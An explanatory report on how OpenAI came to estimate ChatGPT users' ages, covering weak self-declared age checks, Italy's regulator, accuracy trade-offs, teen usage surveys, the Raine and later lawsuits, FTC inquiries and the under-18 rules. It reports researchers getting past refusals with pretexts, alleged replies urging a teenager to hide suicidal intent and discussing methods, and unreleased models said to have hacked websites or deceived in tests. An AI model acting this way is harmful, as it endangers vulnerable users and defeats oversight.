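# ChatGPT's age prediction: how OpenAI came to estimate which users are under 18, and what followed

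## Age checks on ChatGPT before September 2025, and the terms used

Age prediction in ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot, uses to estimate whether an account's user is under 18. OpenAI announced it for ChatGPT's consumer plans in *Our approach to age prediction* on 20 January 2026. If the model classes an account as a minor's, ChatGPT limits some content on it, including sexual role play and graphic violence. An adult misclassified as a minor can lift the limits with a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification company.

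Before September 2025, OpenAI relied on most ChatGPT users to state their age truthfully. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) set the minimum age at 13, or higher where a country's law requires it, and users under 18 must have permission from a parent or guardian. The December 2024 version had the same rules. Nobody checked either condition. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, that a new user only had to enter a birth date that made them at least 13. An eleven-year-old could sign up by choosing a birth year two years too early, and a sixteen-year-old could pass as an adult the same way.

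Italy was an exception. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, restricted OpenAI's handling of personal data, and ChatGPT went offline there. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set the conditions for its return. The authority wanted an immediate age gate that would turn minors away based on the age they entered. It also wanted a plan by 31 May for tools to verify age, which would keep out children under 13 and anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. OpenAI was to begin carrying out that plan by 30 September 2023.

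When ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, a pop-up asked users to confirm that they were over 18, or that they were at least 13 and had parental consent, and the sign-up page asked for a birthday (The Next Web, 2023). OpenAI took users at their word. The Garante later found that the company had no "adequate age verification system" to protect children under 13, and fined it €15 million in December 2024 for this and other violations. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A Rome court annulled it on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the ruling turned almost entirely on one procedural point, which leaves largely open whether the old age check was good enough. Italian users can now be asked for a live selfie, a government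 ID or both, and those who miss the deadline can lose their account until they comply, according to OpenAI's help page *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, current in December 2026.

### Four ways to establish a user's age

Specialists use "age assurance" for any method of finding out a user's age or age group, from a typed birth date to a passport check. The terms for specific methods are less settled, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 27566-1, is meant to standardize them. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* treats OpenAI's phrase "age prediction" as a new example of a company coining its own term for what the industry calls "age inference". In this report, the two terms mean the same thing.

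Self-declaration is the least demanding method for everyone involved. The user enters a birth date or ticks a box, and the service receives only what the user chose to enter. It works for people who answer honestly. Nearly all its errors are minors recorded as adults, because minors have a reason to claim to be older and adults have little reason to claim to be younger. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* dismisses the tick-box outright as a safeguard for chatbots.

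Age prediction uses a model to estimate a user's age from data the service already holds, so the user doesn't have to provide anything extra at the moment of the check. In ChatGPT's case, that data includes the hours at which someone is active and how long the account has existed. Users lose some privacy, because the company analyses their habits in order to sort them, perhaps without their noticing. The estimate is a probability and cannot prove anyone's age. A teacher who spends the evening on ninth-grade algebra may look like a pupil, while a seventeen-year-old with a job and adult interests may not. A new account gives the model very little to go on. But prediction can identify some of the people who would lie in a birth-date box, which explains much of its appeal to a company with hundreds of millions of accounts.

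In facial age estimation, software guesses a user's age from a picture of their face without establishing who they are. It is good at telling a ten-year-old from a forty-year-old but weakest around 18, where the law usually draws the line, because a face changes little between seventeen and nineteen. A service can guard against letting minors through by requiring users to look well over 18, but then it turns away many adults in their early twenties. Users can also present someone else's face, which is why services ask for a live picture instead of an upload.

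A check against an identity document gives the strongest evidence of age but places the greatest burden on the user. A passport or driving licence carries a date of birth recorded by a public authority, along with a name, a number and a photograph. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona reads the birth date from the ID and checks that the user's selfie matches the photo, which guards against the use of someone else's ID. The method fails by shutting out adults who have no accepted ID, or who have one but would rather not send it to a company they have never heard of.

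OpenAI uses "age verification" for any check based on evidence the user supplies, which on ChatGPT means a live selfie, a government ID or both. This blurs the line between verification and facial age estimation, because a selfie shows no birth date and a check based on a selfie alone is still an estimate. OpenAI was already using this kind of evidence before 2026. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that in the autumn of 2025 the company was using another firm, Yoti, which could ask users for a picture or an identity card.

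A service can combine these methods, as OpenAI's January 2026 design does. A model running in the background estimates age, using the user's stated age as one signal among several, and adults who dispute the result can verify their age through Persona. Most people never show a document, which makes the system tolerable to users but almost entirely dependent on how well the model sorts them.

### Missed minors, wrongly flagged adults and the threshold

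A model that classes users as adults or minors can make two kinds of error. A *missed minor* is a user under 18 whom the model classes as an adult. A *wrongly flagged adult* is a user aged 18 or over whom it classes as under 18. Models of this type usually give each account a score, and the service treats accounts that score above a *threshold* chosen by the operator as under 18.

Suppose a model scores ten accounts between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning "more likely a minor". Four of them belong to minors and score 0.92, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.38. The other six belong to adults and score 0.71, 0.45, 0.33, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05. The scores stay as they are, and only the threshold moves:

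| Threshold | Accounts treated as under 18 | Missed minors | Wrongly flagged adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

No setting eliminates both errors, because one adult (at 0.71) scores higher than two of the minors. Only a model that better separates the two groups' scores could reduce both errors at once. Otherwise, the operator has to choose which error it would rather make. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that it defaults to "a safer experience" when it is unsure of someone's age, which amounts to preferring wrongly flagged adults to missed minors.

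At ChatGPT's scale, that preference could affect millions of adults. ChatGPT had about 800 million users in July 2025, according to a JPMorgan Chase figure cited by O'Brien and Ortutay. If nine in ten were adults, a model that wrongly flagged 1% of adults would put 7.2 million people under teenage limits. Complaints would reveal a good deal about this error, since an adult who suddenly meets a refusal may well complain. They would reveal almost nothing about minors the model missed, who have the accounts they wanted and no reason to report the mistake.

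### Minors on ChatGPT by the middle of 2025

Many teenagers used ChatGPT. The clearest count comes from Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted from 25 September to 9 October 2025. In the survey, 64% said they used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. ChatGPT was by far the most popular, used by 59% of teenagers, compared with 23% for Google's Gemini. Even among those aged 13 and 14, near the bottom of the permitted age range, 57% used a chatbot. Much of the use was mundane, with 57% of teenagers having used chatbots to look for information and 54% for help with schoolwork.

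Pew surveyed nobody under 13, ChatGPT's minimum age, so its results don't cover younger children. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), a post by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful content online, cites two other surveys. A British poll by the charity Internet Matters found that 43% of children aged 9 to 17 had used ChatGPT, but that figure is not broken down by age. In the United States, the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that 72% of teenagers had used AI as a companion. That figure should be treated with some caution because it is higher than the share who told Pew they used chatbots at all, so the two surveys must have counted different things. None of these figures shows how many teenagers had given ChatGPT their real birth date and how many had claimed to be adults.

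Giving an honest birth date did not reliably keep minors from explicit material. In April 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch tested ChatGPT's limits on such material and got it to write "graphic erotica". The South African technology site htxt.co.za reported the following day that the chatbot would do the same for a minor's account. OpenAI attributed this to a bug and said it was deploying a fix. Even a perfect age check would not have prevented the problem, because the bug affected accounts already marked as belonging to minors.

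*Fake Friend* (2025), published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in August, tested the same weakness more systematically. Researchers opened three free accounts with a stated age of 13 and a location in the United States, and were not asked for evidence of a parent's consent. They gave each account a persona: a depressed girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy curious about alcohol and drugs. Each persona had a list of 20 prompts and up to two hours of conversation with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers also took up the chatbot's own suggestions. When it refused a request, saying that it was for a friend or a presentation was often enough to get an answer. Of the 60 prompts, 45 drew a reply that the researchers labelled harmful, meaning that it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour.

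The most widely quoted figure, 53%, came from a separate test. The group sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, which lets software use a model without the ChatGPT app. Researchers read all 1,200 replies, with a second person checking the labels, and judged 638 harmful. The requests did not come from the three teenage accounts, so the 53% measures how readily the model answered such questions from anyone, not how often ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 13-year-olds.

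The conversations in the ChatGPT app are more directly relevant to minors, and their results look worse than those from the API, where only 36 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful reply even once in 20 attempts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggested that hidden instructions in the app might make the model more compliant. The researchers' persistence is at least as likely an explanation, since each API prompt was sent with no earlier conversation and nobody to argue with a refusal. The Center also ran no adult accounts through the same prompts, so its results cannot establish whether a stated age of 13 made ChatGPT any more careful.

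The transcripts suggest that it made little difference. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. O'Brien and Ortutay reported that the chatbot typically warned against risky behaviour and often gave a crisis hotline, but then supplied detailed plans anyway. In the exchange about alcohol, it appeared to ignore both the registered birth date and a prompt in which the user said he was a boy and weighed 50 kilograms. OpenAI did not directly address the findings, but said it was still refining how ChatGPT could "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations" and was working on better ways to detect distress.

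That reply did not mention age. Later in August, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. On 16 September, within six weeks of the reply, the company published *Building towards age prediction* (2025), in which it committed to putting teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where those principles conflict.

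## The lawsuits and the FTC inquiry over teenagers and ChatGPT

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine filed their suit in the California Superior Court for San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four and a half months after their son Adam died. They sued both as his parents and as his legal successors, which lets them pursue claims Adam could have brought had he lived. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. The family is represented by the law firm Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group now called Tech Justice Law, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

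Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, a later version of the suit, gives the fullest account of the family's allegations. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork such as geometry and chemistry. He also asked about getting into university and California's rules for teenage drivers. Late that autumn he began writing about loneliness and anxiety, and then about suicide. The Raines allege that ChatGPT kept him talking instead of steering him towards professional help, belittled his closeness to his brother, and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. They say it discussed suicide methods with him from January 2025 and offered to draft a farewell note in his last days. He died on 11 April 2025, aged 16.

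The Raines blame OpenAI's design choices rather than a malfunction. They object to several features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used: a memory that stored personal details, human-sounding empathy, and a strong tendency to agree with the user. They also accuse OpenAI of loosening its rules twice. ChatGPT had at first refused to discuss self-harm. The family says that on 8 May 2024 OpenAI instead instructed the model to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. On 12 February 2025, they say, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked the model to "take extra care".

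Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The Raines attribute this to the February change. The timing fits, but a boy in growing distress might have written more under the old rules too, and one user's history is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

The Raines' allegation about detection is harder to answer. When they first sued, they said that OpenAI's own moderation software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. If that is right, OpenAI had a warning about Adam that did not depend on knowing his age. The family also drew on test results that OpenAI published with its GPT-5 model in August 2025. GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions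 when testers sent a single prompt, but its score fell to 73.5% in conversations of several turns. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate had also found that summer that a little persistence often got them past a refusal.

The suit has seven causes of action. Two rest on strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In California a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. The Raines say GPT-4o fails both tests, and that OpenAI also failed to warn users of the danger. Two negligence claims concern the same design and lack of warnings but require proof of carelessness. A fifth claim invokes California's law against unfair business practices. The wrongful death claim seeks compensation for the parents' own loss,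 and the survival action pursues the claims Adam would have had. The strict liability claims depend on whether the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, because strict product liability does not ordinarily cover services.

In their negligence claim, the Raines argue that a reasonable company would have built in age verification and parental controls. In August 2025 they asked the court to order mandatory age verification for ChatGPT users, and parental consent and controls for every minor. They also wanted OpenAI to alert parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, automatically end conversations about suicide methods, warn users about psychological dependency, and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

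An age check alone would have done little for Adam. At 16, he was allowed to use ChatGPT under OpenAI's terms with a parent's permission. The other measures on the family's list would have had to protect him, once OpenAI knew that the account belonged to a minor. His chat history, which OpenAI had on its servers, included questions about homework, university admissions and the rules for teenage drivers, so the company could have inferred that he was probably in high school.

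OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The same day, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to make its case with respect for the people involved.

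The two sides' accounts of the chats conflict less than they seem to, because ChatGPT could have recommended help a hundred times and also given the replies the family complains of. The Associated Press had seen ChatGPT do both in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's transcripts.

OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of the service. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, citing NBC News, reports that the company relied on its user agreement, which forbids teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission, to get around its safeguards, or to use it for self-harm. The permission argument is awkward for OpenAI because the company had never checked whether any teenager had permission, which in effect left Adam, who was sixteen, to enforce the rule on himself.

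The company's other main defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. Courts have not settled whether it covers text that a company's own model generates. If it does, the case could end before a jury hears anything about age checks. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had no satisfactory explanation for the chatbot's conduct in Adam's last hours, according to All Global News.

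### The later suits and how many concern minors

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. By All Global News' count, three concerned suicides and four concerned psychotic episodes that the plaintiffs attribute to ChatGPT. Only one of the seven was about a minor, Amaurie Lacey of Georgia, who died at 17. Zane Shamblin, whose family also sued over his death, was 23. Jacob Irwin of Wisconsin survived, and in an amended complaint that Tech Justice Law (2025) filed for him in December, he asks for damages and for "reasonable safeguards for consumers across all AI products".

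The 2026 lawsuits were just as varied. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, alleges that OpenAI's drive to dominate the market nearly killed him. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reported on a mother who sued over her daughter's suicide and blames the chatbot's design. In Florida, a woman sued over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the federal court there to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

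Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, who was 15. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental illness, and that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. Two of the other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say the chatbot drove them into psychosis over several months. Tech Justice Law (2026) quotes Habib's father, Charbel, asking what purpose there is in letting the chatbot engage with children at all. His objection goes beyond weak age checks, since OpenAI allows 15-year-olds to use ChatGPT.

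At least three of the people whose deaths led to these suits were therefore minors: Habib was 15, Raine 16 and Lacey 17. Their cases are a small part of the total. Tech Justice Law had brought a dozen complaints against OpenAI before October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), and the four new ones make about sixteen. Plaintiffs who sue in their own names, as Irwin and Lines do, are adults, and a system that looks for minors does not help them. Age prediction could have helped the three teenagers only if OpenAI was treating their accounts as adults'. If a teenager has given an honest birth date, the model has nothing to correct, and the teenager's protection depends on how well the teen settings work.

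The California cases are moving slowly. OpenAI reported that the court had coordinated a number of them into a single proceeding before one judge, titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law expects the October suits to join it. Neither Tech Justice Law's announcement nor Bernard and Hendrix's review of the litigation mentions a trial date, a ruling on liability or a settlement. According to public reporting, no court has yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to check Adam Raine's age.

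### The FTC's inquiry and its later subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots and minors on 11 September 2025. The commissioners voted 3–0 to send orders under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the agency require companies to answer detailed questions for a study. The study has no specific law-enforcement purpose, and receiving an order doesn't mean that the agency suspects a company of breaking the law.

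The FTC's inquiry covered seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC wanted to know how they test their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from users' engagement, and what they tell parents about the risks. It also asked what they do to limit use by minors, how they "monitor and enforce compliance" with their own rules, including age restrictions, and how they comply with the federal rule on children's online privacy, which protects those under 13. OpenAI would have had little to report about enforcing age limits, because in September 2025 it still took most users' birth dates on trust.

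The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned at the time that such studies often take years, because FTC staff must collect the answers, write a report and get the commission's approval to publish it. Lennett noted in Tech Policy Press that the agency set no public deadline. More than a year later, it appears to have published no findings, and the inquiry has produced no public evidence of how well any of the companies identifies minors. The inquiry may still have influenced the companies, since they had to explain their safeguards in writing to a regulator that can also sue them.

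The FTC went further on 14 October 2026, when it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. These are a form of subpoena that the agency uses to gather evidence before possible litigation. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), citing an unnamed person familiar with the investigation, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to make senior executives testify.

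Curi traces these subpoenas to a run of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, whose *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) places them in an investigation that began in the summer of 2026. Neither source connects them with the 2025 inquiry into children and chatbots. The recipients also suggest that the two are separate, because Anthropic received no order in 2025, while Character Technologies and Snap, whose chatbots were part of the child-safety study, do not appear among the companies subpoenaed. The requests for marketing and privacy documents could still turn up material about minors as a by-product.

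### The attorneys general and the Senate hearing

On 25 August 2025, one day before the Raines sued, 44 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. On 5 September the attorneys general of California and Delaware sent OpenAI a separate letter, in which they raised Adam Raine's death and told the company that its safeguards had not worked. These two had unusual leverage. Their offices were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, because the company's non-profit parent is registered in Delaware and based in California.

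On 16 September, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on harm from AI chatbots. Matthew Raine testified about his son's months of using ChatGPT. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, also testified. OpenAI published its plan for age prediction the same day.

In 2026, after the system was already running, states went from sending letters to suing. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate but coordinated suits that share long identical passages. Their main accusation, as Bernard and Hendrix explain, is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states emphasize assurances made to parents, and say the 12+ and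 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app helped create a false impression of safety.

In the state suits, the attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of collecting and using children's data without proper consent, and without taking suitable steps to find out whether users were children. Nine months of age prediction had plainly not persuaded them that OpenAI knew which of its users were young. Their claims are still untested, and the states had used much the same approach against Meta, which reached a settlement with them in August 2026. A mother and her two children made a related complaint about data on 13 October, in a proposed class action in federal court in California that is about privacy, not injury or death.

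### Whether this pressure produced age prediction

It is tempting to treat age prediction as OpenAI's answer to the Raine suit and the inquiries, and the dates make that plausible:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | OpenAI states that it is exploring whether to allow explicit material in age-appropriate settings |
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue; OpenAI publishes plans for better crisis safeguards |
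| 5 September 2025 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to answer its questions |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI announces its plan for age prediction; the Senate subcommittee meets |
| 14 October 2025 | Altman promises erotica for verified adults as age checks expand |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the rollout of age prediction |
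| March 2026 | OpenAI shelves adult mode |

The strongest evidence comes from the three weeks after the suit. On the day the Raines filed, OpenAI published a post about helping people in distress. Bloomberg Law's summary of the post mentions improvements to how ChatGPT blocks content and easier access to emergency services, but not estimating users' ages. Over the next three weeks, California and Delaware sent their letter and the FTC asked its questions about age restrictions. On 16 September, the day Adam's father testified, OpenAI presented age prediction as a central part of its plans for teenagers. With so much at stake, the company probably considered the hearing when it chose that date.

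OpenAI could have decided on an announcement in three weeks, but it could hardly have designed and tested a system for hundreds of millions of users in that time. It described a system it was still building, and the rollout took another four months. The timing can explain why OpenAI made the announcement when it did, but not when the work began. The idea was not new to the company, since the Italian regulator had asked it for a plan to verify ages in 2023.

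OpenAI said that teenagers need more protection than adults, even if that means less privacy and freedom. This explanation is consistent with age prediction being a response to the lawsuits, although the company did not present it as a concession. The Raines had asked for mandatory age verification, but OpenAI chose to estimate age instead, which is more likely to miss minors.

The rival explanation is that OpenAI needed a way to keep minors from accessing adult content. In May 2024, well before the Raine suit, OpenAI published the first version of the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow explicit material in age-appropriate contexts. That would require a way to tell adults from minors. On 16 September 2025, in a post accompanying the age-prediction plan, Altman wrote that an adult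 who asks ChatGPT for flirtatious talk should get it. Four weeks later he promised erotica for verified adults and explicitly linked it to the expansion of age checks.

But restricting erotica to adults can't be OpenAI's only reason for predicting age. The company shelved adult mode in March 2026 and kept age prediction, then used it to place accounts in ChatGPT for Teens, the fuller under-18 version it launched that August. If OpenAI had only wanted to sell adult content, it would have had little reason to keep annoying adults by wrongly flagging them as minors. However, this is better evidence of its motives in 2026 than in 2025. By 2026 it had built the system and told regulators and parents about it, and withdrawing it in the middle of the litigation would have looked terrible.

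The two explanations also support each other. A company that wants to give adults more freedom has to keep minors out of the adult version, and lawsuits over teenagers' deaths increase the legal risk of failing to do so. Without age prediction, OpenAI could have put everyone under stricter limits, which would have answered some of the Raines' complaints but frustrated adult users. Age prediction let it tighten the rules for minors while keeping them looser for adults. Judging by the public evidence, it is most likely that OpenAI already had a commercial interest in telling adults from minors, and that the pressure of August and September 2025 made the work urgent and led the company to present it as teen safety.

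Internal documents could show whether that is right, especially any that date the start of the project or record why managers approved it. The plaintiffs in California can demand such documents if their cases reach discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The state suits of 2026 may bring out others, but those suits came too late to have caused the January rollout.

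## OpenAI's plan of September to December 2025 and its rules for under-18 accounts

OpenAI published two posts on 16 September 2025. One described the age-prediction system it planned to build. In the other, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Sam Altman (2025) explained why the company wanted the system. He named three principles that he said were in conflict, and ranked them differently for teenagers than for adults.

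### Altman's ranking of safety, freedom and privacy

Altman argued that people tell ChatGPT the kind of thing they would tell a doctor or lawyer, so their chats deserve the same legal privacy protection. OpenAI was pressing policymakers to grant it. He also promised security features that would hide conversations even from OpenAI's employees, except that automated systems would look for serious misuse, and the gravest cases, such as a threat to someone's life, might go to a human reviewer.

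He wanted adults to use ChatGPT as they liked "within very broad bounds of safety". For teenagers, he put safety ahead of privacy and freedom, arguing that the technology is new and powerful and that minors need significant protection from it.

Because OpenAI's rules were stricter for teenagers than for adults, it had to tell the two groups apart. Altman said the company would estimate age from how people use ChatGPT, and "in some cases or countries" might also ask for an ID. He called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

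Adults give up some privacy even if Persona never contacts them to ask for ID, because the model has to analyse their habits too. Altman does not acknowledge this loss in his post.

### The objections, and OpenAI's answer

Fairplay (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns against marketing to children, raised the most fundamental objection the same day. Its executive director, Josh Golin, argued that OpenAI should not aim ChatGPT at minors at all "until it is proven safe for them". Better age prediction cannot meet that objection, because even a perfect model would only put every teenager in the teen version, and Golin's complaint was that nobody had shown that version to be safe. He added that OpenAI had said nothing about collecting less data from teenagers or making the chatbot less human-like, and that it still relied on parents to manage the risks. He also called the announcement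 a cynical attempt to undermine that day's Senate hearing and stall regulation.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Fairplay directly. The closest it came at the time was a remark by Altman on X, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, that he didn't expect everyone to agree with the trade-offs but thought it important to explain them. OpenAI gave a fuller argument on 6 November in *Introducing the Teen Safety Blueprint* (2025), writing that young people deserve technology that "expands opportunity and protects their well-being" and that it was not waiting for regulation before putting protections in place.

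This argument has some merit. More than half of American teenagers were using ChatGPT that autumn, according to Pew, many of them for schoolwork. To exclude them, OpenAI would first have had to identify them, either with the same kind of model or by asking every user for an ID. But Fairplay had the stronger argument on this point, because Golin had asked for evidence that the chatbot was safe for teenagers, and its popularity with them is not evidence of that.

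In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025) praised Altman's candour but rejected the premise of his post that safety for teenagers must reduce privacy. J, a former head of youth policy at Meta who now advises companies on the subject, pointed to methods that might provide both. For example, a cryptographic proof can confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing anything else about them, and software can estimate age on the user's own device. She also warned that predicting age from behaviour comes close to surveillance, while collecting less data could make the predictions less accurate and let younger teenagers go undetected.

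J's practical questions were harder to dismiss. J asked how accurate the model must be when a mistake can mean treating a 13-year-old as an adult, and how a teenager or a parent can contest the result. OpenAI set no accuracy target in either September post. It promised adults wrongly flagged as under 18 a way to prove their age, but offered no equivalent procedure for parents if the model classified their child as an adult. Those parents could link the child's account to their own, but only if they knew the account existed and the child agreed.

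### When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age

If OpenAI was "not confident about someone's age" or had incomplete information, it would apply the under-18 experience, which adults could leave by proving their age. Previously, OpenAI had taken users at their word about their age.

How many adults the rule would affect depends on what counts as doubt. A new account has almost no history, so on a literal reading every new adult user would start with teen settings. On a looser reading, only accounts with some sign that the user is young would get them. OpenAI did not publish the level of confidence it required, so outsiders could not tell whether the rule was very cautious or fairly permissive.

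The default protects only minors whose accounts look ambiguous, so it also doesn't help when the model is confident but wrong. For example, if a sixteen-year-old has entered a false birth date and mostly asks about tax and spreadsheets, the model may mistake the account for an adult's.

In its Teen Safety Blueprint, which it offered to policymakers as a starting point for standards, OpenAI recommended the default to the whole industry. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) lists it among five suggestions to AI companies, alongside identifying teenagers and treating them accordingly. The Blueprint also applies the default to people who use a chatbot without logging in, because the company has no birth date or account history for them and their age is always in doubt. Otherwise, a teenager could escape the limits by logging out. The extension also means that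 an adult who wants the full version has to log in, which gives OpenAI more data about them.

It is unclear whether the rule works for logged-out users. In August 2026, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed among the unknowns how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. If every logged-out visitor received the under-18 version, OpenAI would have little need to detect the teenagers among them.

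In the Blueprint, OpenAI also wanted to take age information from operating systems and app stores where possible. A parent who sets up a child's phone often enters the child's age, and the phone could pass an age group to ChatGPT without OpenAI studying the child's chats. That would answer part of J's complaint about surveillance. It would also move much of the work, and some of the blame for errors, to companies such as Apple and Google. The age group could be wrong, though, if someone entered the wrong age on the device or a child borrowed a parent's tablet. People can also use ChatGPT in a web browser, without going through an app store.

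### What changed on an under-18 account

By December 2025, OpenAI was applying teen settings to users who gave an age under 18 when they signed up and to teenagers whose accounts were linked to a parent's. Age prediction was to add minors who had done neither. On all these accounts, the settings reduced:

- graphic content, including violence and gore
- viral challenges
- sexual, romantic or violent role play
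- extreme beauty ideals

OpenAI used the word "reduced" and did not promise to remove all such material. Its September plan was stricter about graphic sexual content, which OpenAI said it would block.

A second set of rules, the Under-18 Principles, governed how ChatGPT should behave when a teenager raised a difficult subject. OpenAI added them to its Model Spec on 18 December. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) summarized them as four commitments. ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, and encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help. It should treat teenagers "like teens", without condescending to them or treating them as adults, and be open about what they can expect from it.

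The model was to take extra care when a teenager brought up suicide or self-harm, eating disorders or body image, drugs or other dangerous activities, or sexually explicit material or role play, and when a teenager wanted help hiding unsafe behaviour. That summer, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate had posed as 13-year-olds and tested ChatGPT on three of these subjects: self-harm, drugs and eating disorders.

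In his September post, Altman gives the example of a user who asks for help with a short story in which the main character dies by suicide. ChatGPT should help an adult write the story, although by default it should not give anyone instructions for suicide. With a teenager, it should not discuss suicide, even for fiction. Under the December principles, it should instead offer a safer alternative and encourage the teenager to talk to someone they trust. If there seems to be an imminent risk, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

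There is good reason to treat fiction this way, because a short story can be a pretext for getting past a refusal, like the presentations the Center's researchers invented. But most teenagers who write about death are not trying to get around the rules. Taken literally, Altman's version would stop ChatGPT from helping a pupil with a modern retelling of *Romeo and Juliet*, or a novelist whom the model had wrongly flagged as under 18.

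How ChatGPT refuses a request also matters. J, whose firm tests chatbots for harm to young users, wrote that teenagers judge from a chatbot's tone whether it is worth confiding in. A flat refusal may lead a lonely teenager to look for comfort somewhere riskier, while a gentle redirection can keep the conversation open. OpenAI's commitment not to be condescending is consistent with this view, but it is much harder to check than a ban on certain content.

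OpenAI softened its language on suicide between September and December. In September, Altman ruled out discussing suicide with teenagers, whereas the December post described the model taking "extra care" when discussing it. J's argument gives one reason to prefer the softer rule, because a teenager who admits to suicidal thoughts needs an answer. But the wording is unfortunate, because "take extra care" is also one of the instructions the Raines object to in their complaint.

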